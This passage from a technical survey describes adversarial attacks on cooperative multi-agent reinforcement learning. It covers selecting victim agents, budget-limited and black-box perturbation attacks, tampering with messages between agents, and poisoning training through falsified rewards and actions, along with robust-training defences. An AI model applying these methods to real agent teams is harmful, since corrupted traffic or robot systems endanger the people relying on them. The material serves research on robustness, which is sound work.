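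They therefore estimate the damage without training an attacker for every group. The estimate starts from the ordinary Bellman equation and subtracts

(εᵢ + ξ + εᵢξ) · ‖Q‖

from the value of agent i at every step. Here εᵢ is the attacker's degree of control over agent i, from 0 to 1, ξ is the average control over all agents, and ‖Q‖ measures the size of the agent's Q-values. The three terms represent the agent's own failure, the failure of others and the interaction between the two.

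The formula is a crude measure of damage. If all of an agent's actions were worth 10, changing its action would do no harm, but the formula would still subtract something. But it ranks attacks well. Its correlation with the results of attackers trained by reinforcement learning was 0.97 in one environment and 0.91 in another.

The attacker then adds agents to the group one at a time. A greedy version always adds the agent that increases the estimated damage most, and another version learns the order by reinforcement learning. The greedy version can overlook agents that back each other up. Suppose robots A and B can both do the same job, worth 10, while only C can do a job worth 3 and only D can do a job worth 2. An attacker who can disable two robots does the most damage, 10, by disabling A and B. The greedy attacker disables C and D for a damage of 5, because disabling only A or only B does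 no damage.

The baselines included random selection, selecting the agents with the most connections, and three learning or search methods. One or the other of the two new versions, greedy and learned selection, did the most damage in 17 of 18 tests. In a simulated battle where the attacker controlled 18 of the 144 agents, the team's reward was 731 with random selection, 650 with the best baseline, 611 with greedy selection and 505 with learned selection. The learned version beat the greedy one in 10 of the 18 tests, especially when the attacker controlled many agents.

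These attackers choose their victims at the start of an episode and keep them throughout. *Budget-Efficient Attacks and Robustness Training for Cooperative MARL*, presented at ICML in 2026, lets the attacker choose both the time steps and the agents under a limited budget. It separates this decision from the choice of replacement actions. With five agents that have ten actions each, the attacker can leave each agent alone or force one of its actions, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 options per step. Choosing only which agents to attack leaves 2⁵ = 32 options. The separation does not weaken the attack if the attacker solves both parts perfectly, because the best attack is the best set of replacement actions for the best choice of agents.

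In StarCraft tests, this attack was stronger than earlier ones with the same budget. Teams trained against it became substantially more robust to attacks on a few steps, and the training took less computation. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, prepare a team for attackers whose goals it doesn't know. They group possible attackers by how much harm each does to a reference team, then train their own team against the whole range. Across several benchmarks, their teams withstood many kinds of attack better than teams trained with earlier methods.

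### Attacks with very little knowledge

An attacker with limited knowledge can also disrupt a team. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the agents' observations but not their actions, rewards or policies. Agents that work together usually have related observations, so the attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. The attacker then perturbs the observations to make these predictions as wrong as possible, so two agents chasing the same target may see it in different places.

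A second attack requires no knowledge of the observations. It adds a different pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's input. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that for any two agents, the products of matching entries sum to zero. For two agents with two input values each, the patterns could be (+ε, +ε) and (+ε, −ε).

The researchers tested 22 tasks with several values of ε. Their baselines were random noise, a white-box attack that makes each agent's preferred action less likely, and an attack on a substitute policy trained to imitate the victims. In 6 of 10 foraging tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack while using less information. The attack that reads observations came close to the white-box attack in two StarCraft tasks, and recordings of 1,000 time steps were enough to prepare it.

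The attacker can also use the prediction network to choose victims. Agents whose observations are easiest to predict probably hold information that the whole team shares. When the attacker could perturb only some of the agents, choosing these predictable agents instead of random ones increased the damage from the orthogonal patterns by an average of 11.5 percentage points in the foraging tasks and about 6 in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks.

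None of these attacks plans ahead, and neither does the white-box baseline, so an attack that comes close to the baseline may still be far from the best attack. Total reward can also fail to reflect some of the harm. In one foraging task, the agents took almost four times as long to finish, which would waste time and energy in a real system.

### False messages between agents

Many teams of agents share information by sending messages, which an attacker can alter in transit. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, study a white-box attacker who changes some of the messages that one agent receives in a given step. The attacker uses the same gradient to choose the step, the agent and the messages. The gradient measures how strongly each message affects a loss, such as one that favours actions with low Q-values. For each agent, the attacker picks the messages with the largest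 gradients. It then selects the agent with the largest total and attacks if that total exceeds a threshold.

The baselines used rules from single-agent attacks to choose when to attack and which victim to target, including the 2017 rule based on the gap between the best and worst action. They picked messages at random. The table shows the reward of up to 20 cars that share their observations while crossing four junctions. The attacker could change each message it altered by a distance of at most 1. Without an attack, the reward was −28.2.

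| Attack | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, weighted by Q-values | −169.8 | −210.6 | −190.4 |
| Gap between best and worst action | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 |
| Ratio of best to worst action | −29.1 | −29.4 | −29.2 |

The attack in the last row changed the car's action every time it struck, yet did almost no damage. A car can only stop or go, so the attacks differ only in when they cause the wrong action and in which car. The ratio rule evidently struck when stopping or going made little difference.

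The gradient attack raised the number of collisions per episode from 0.14 to 13.55 when applied at 25% of steps. It did less damage at 75% of steps than at 50%, so it can't have been the best possible attack.

Standen and colleagues report in the conference version that the new attack did the most damage in half of 30 scenarios, and in those it improved on the baselines by an average of 42%. Some attacks raised the team's reward. In a navigation task, attacking a quarter of the steps raised it from 1.56 to about 2, so the team's policy can't have been optimal. Teams that had learned to exchange short codes instead of full observations were much harder to harm. On the same four junctions, their reward was −25.8 without an attack and never fell below −32.8 with one.

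### Teams that are still learning

An attacker that poisons the training of several agents has to make the target policy attractive to all of them at once. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023), the attacker can replace actions and falsify rewards. The total size of the attack is the number of actions replaced plus the sum of the changes to rewards, over all agents and steps. Because the agents may have different interests, they learn towards a Nash equilibrium, and the attacker has to make its target policy the only equilibrium.

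Liu and Lai prove that an attacker who changes only actions, or only rewards, sometimes can't achieve this without a lot of tampering. To limit tampering, the attacker must leave agents alone when they follow the target. If the target gives one agent the lowest reward available, the attacker can't make that agent's other choices look worse. An attacker who changed only actions had the same problem with the track robot without a brake. For rewards, the proof assumes that false rewards stay in the normal range from 0 to 1, because values outside it would be easy to detect.

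Combining the two channels solves the problem. Whenever an agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The agent's choice then no longer affects what happens next, but departing from the target always pays less. Let R(T) be a bound on each agent's regret over T steps, and let r be the smallest reward that any agent earns by following the target. As with a single learner, the regret limits the number of departures, here to R(T)/r per agent. Each departure costs the attacker at most 1 for the action and 1 for the reward. For m agents, the expected total is therefore at most

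2m · R(T)/r

The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment or the agents' learning methods, but r has to be positive.

The cost bound for attacks on actions alone grows with m³. When any agent departs from the target actions, the attacker imposes either those actions or a worse set on the whole team. Each agent that follows the target raises the chance of the better outcome by only 1/(2m). With ten agents, that is 1/20, so the agents take longer to learn to follow the target, and each departure may require the attacker to replace ten actions.

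If the attacker doesn't know which target policy would serve it best, it first has to explore. While exploring, it overrides every action and gives every agent a reward of 1, so the agents learn nothing about which actions are better. For agents that use V-learning, the total cost over K episodes grows as K^(2/3).

Planning for all learners together can also reduce how much an attacker needs to change the rewards. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two players and two actions. Action 1 earns a player 3 or 1, depending on what the other player does, and action 2 earns 2 or 0 in the same two cases. Whatever the other player does, action 1 earns 1 more than action 2, so an attacker who wants both players to choose action 1 doesn't need to change any rewards. An attacker who considered each player separately would see only that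 action 2 sometimes earns more than action 1, and would change the rewards unnecessarily.

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who controls only the learner's partner and can't falsify anything. Suppose the learner earns 1 for matching its partner's choice of A or B, and 0.8 for doing nothing. By default the partner always chooses A, so the learner does too. To teach the learner to do nothing, the attacker makes the partner choose B slightly more than 20% of the time, which lowers the value of choosing A to just under 0.8. The size of the attack is how far the partner departs from its default behaviour. If doing nothing earned only 0.4, no attack would work, because whatever the partner did, either A or B would match at least half the time. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such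 an attack exists is NP-hard in general.
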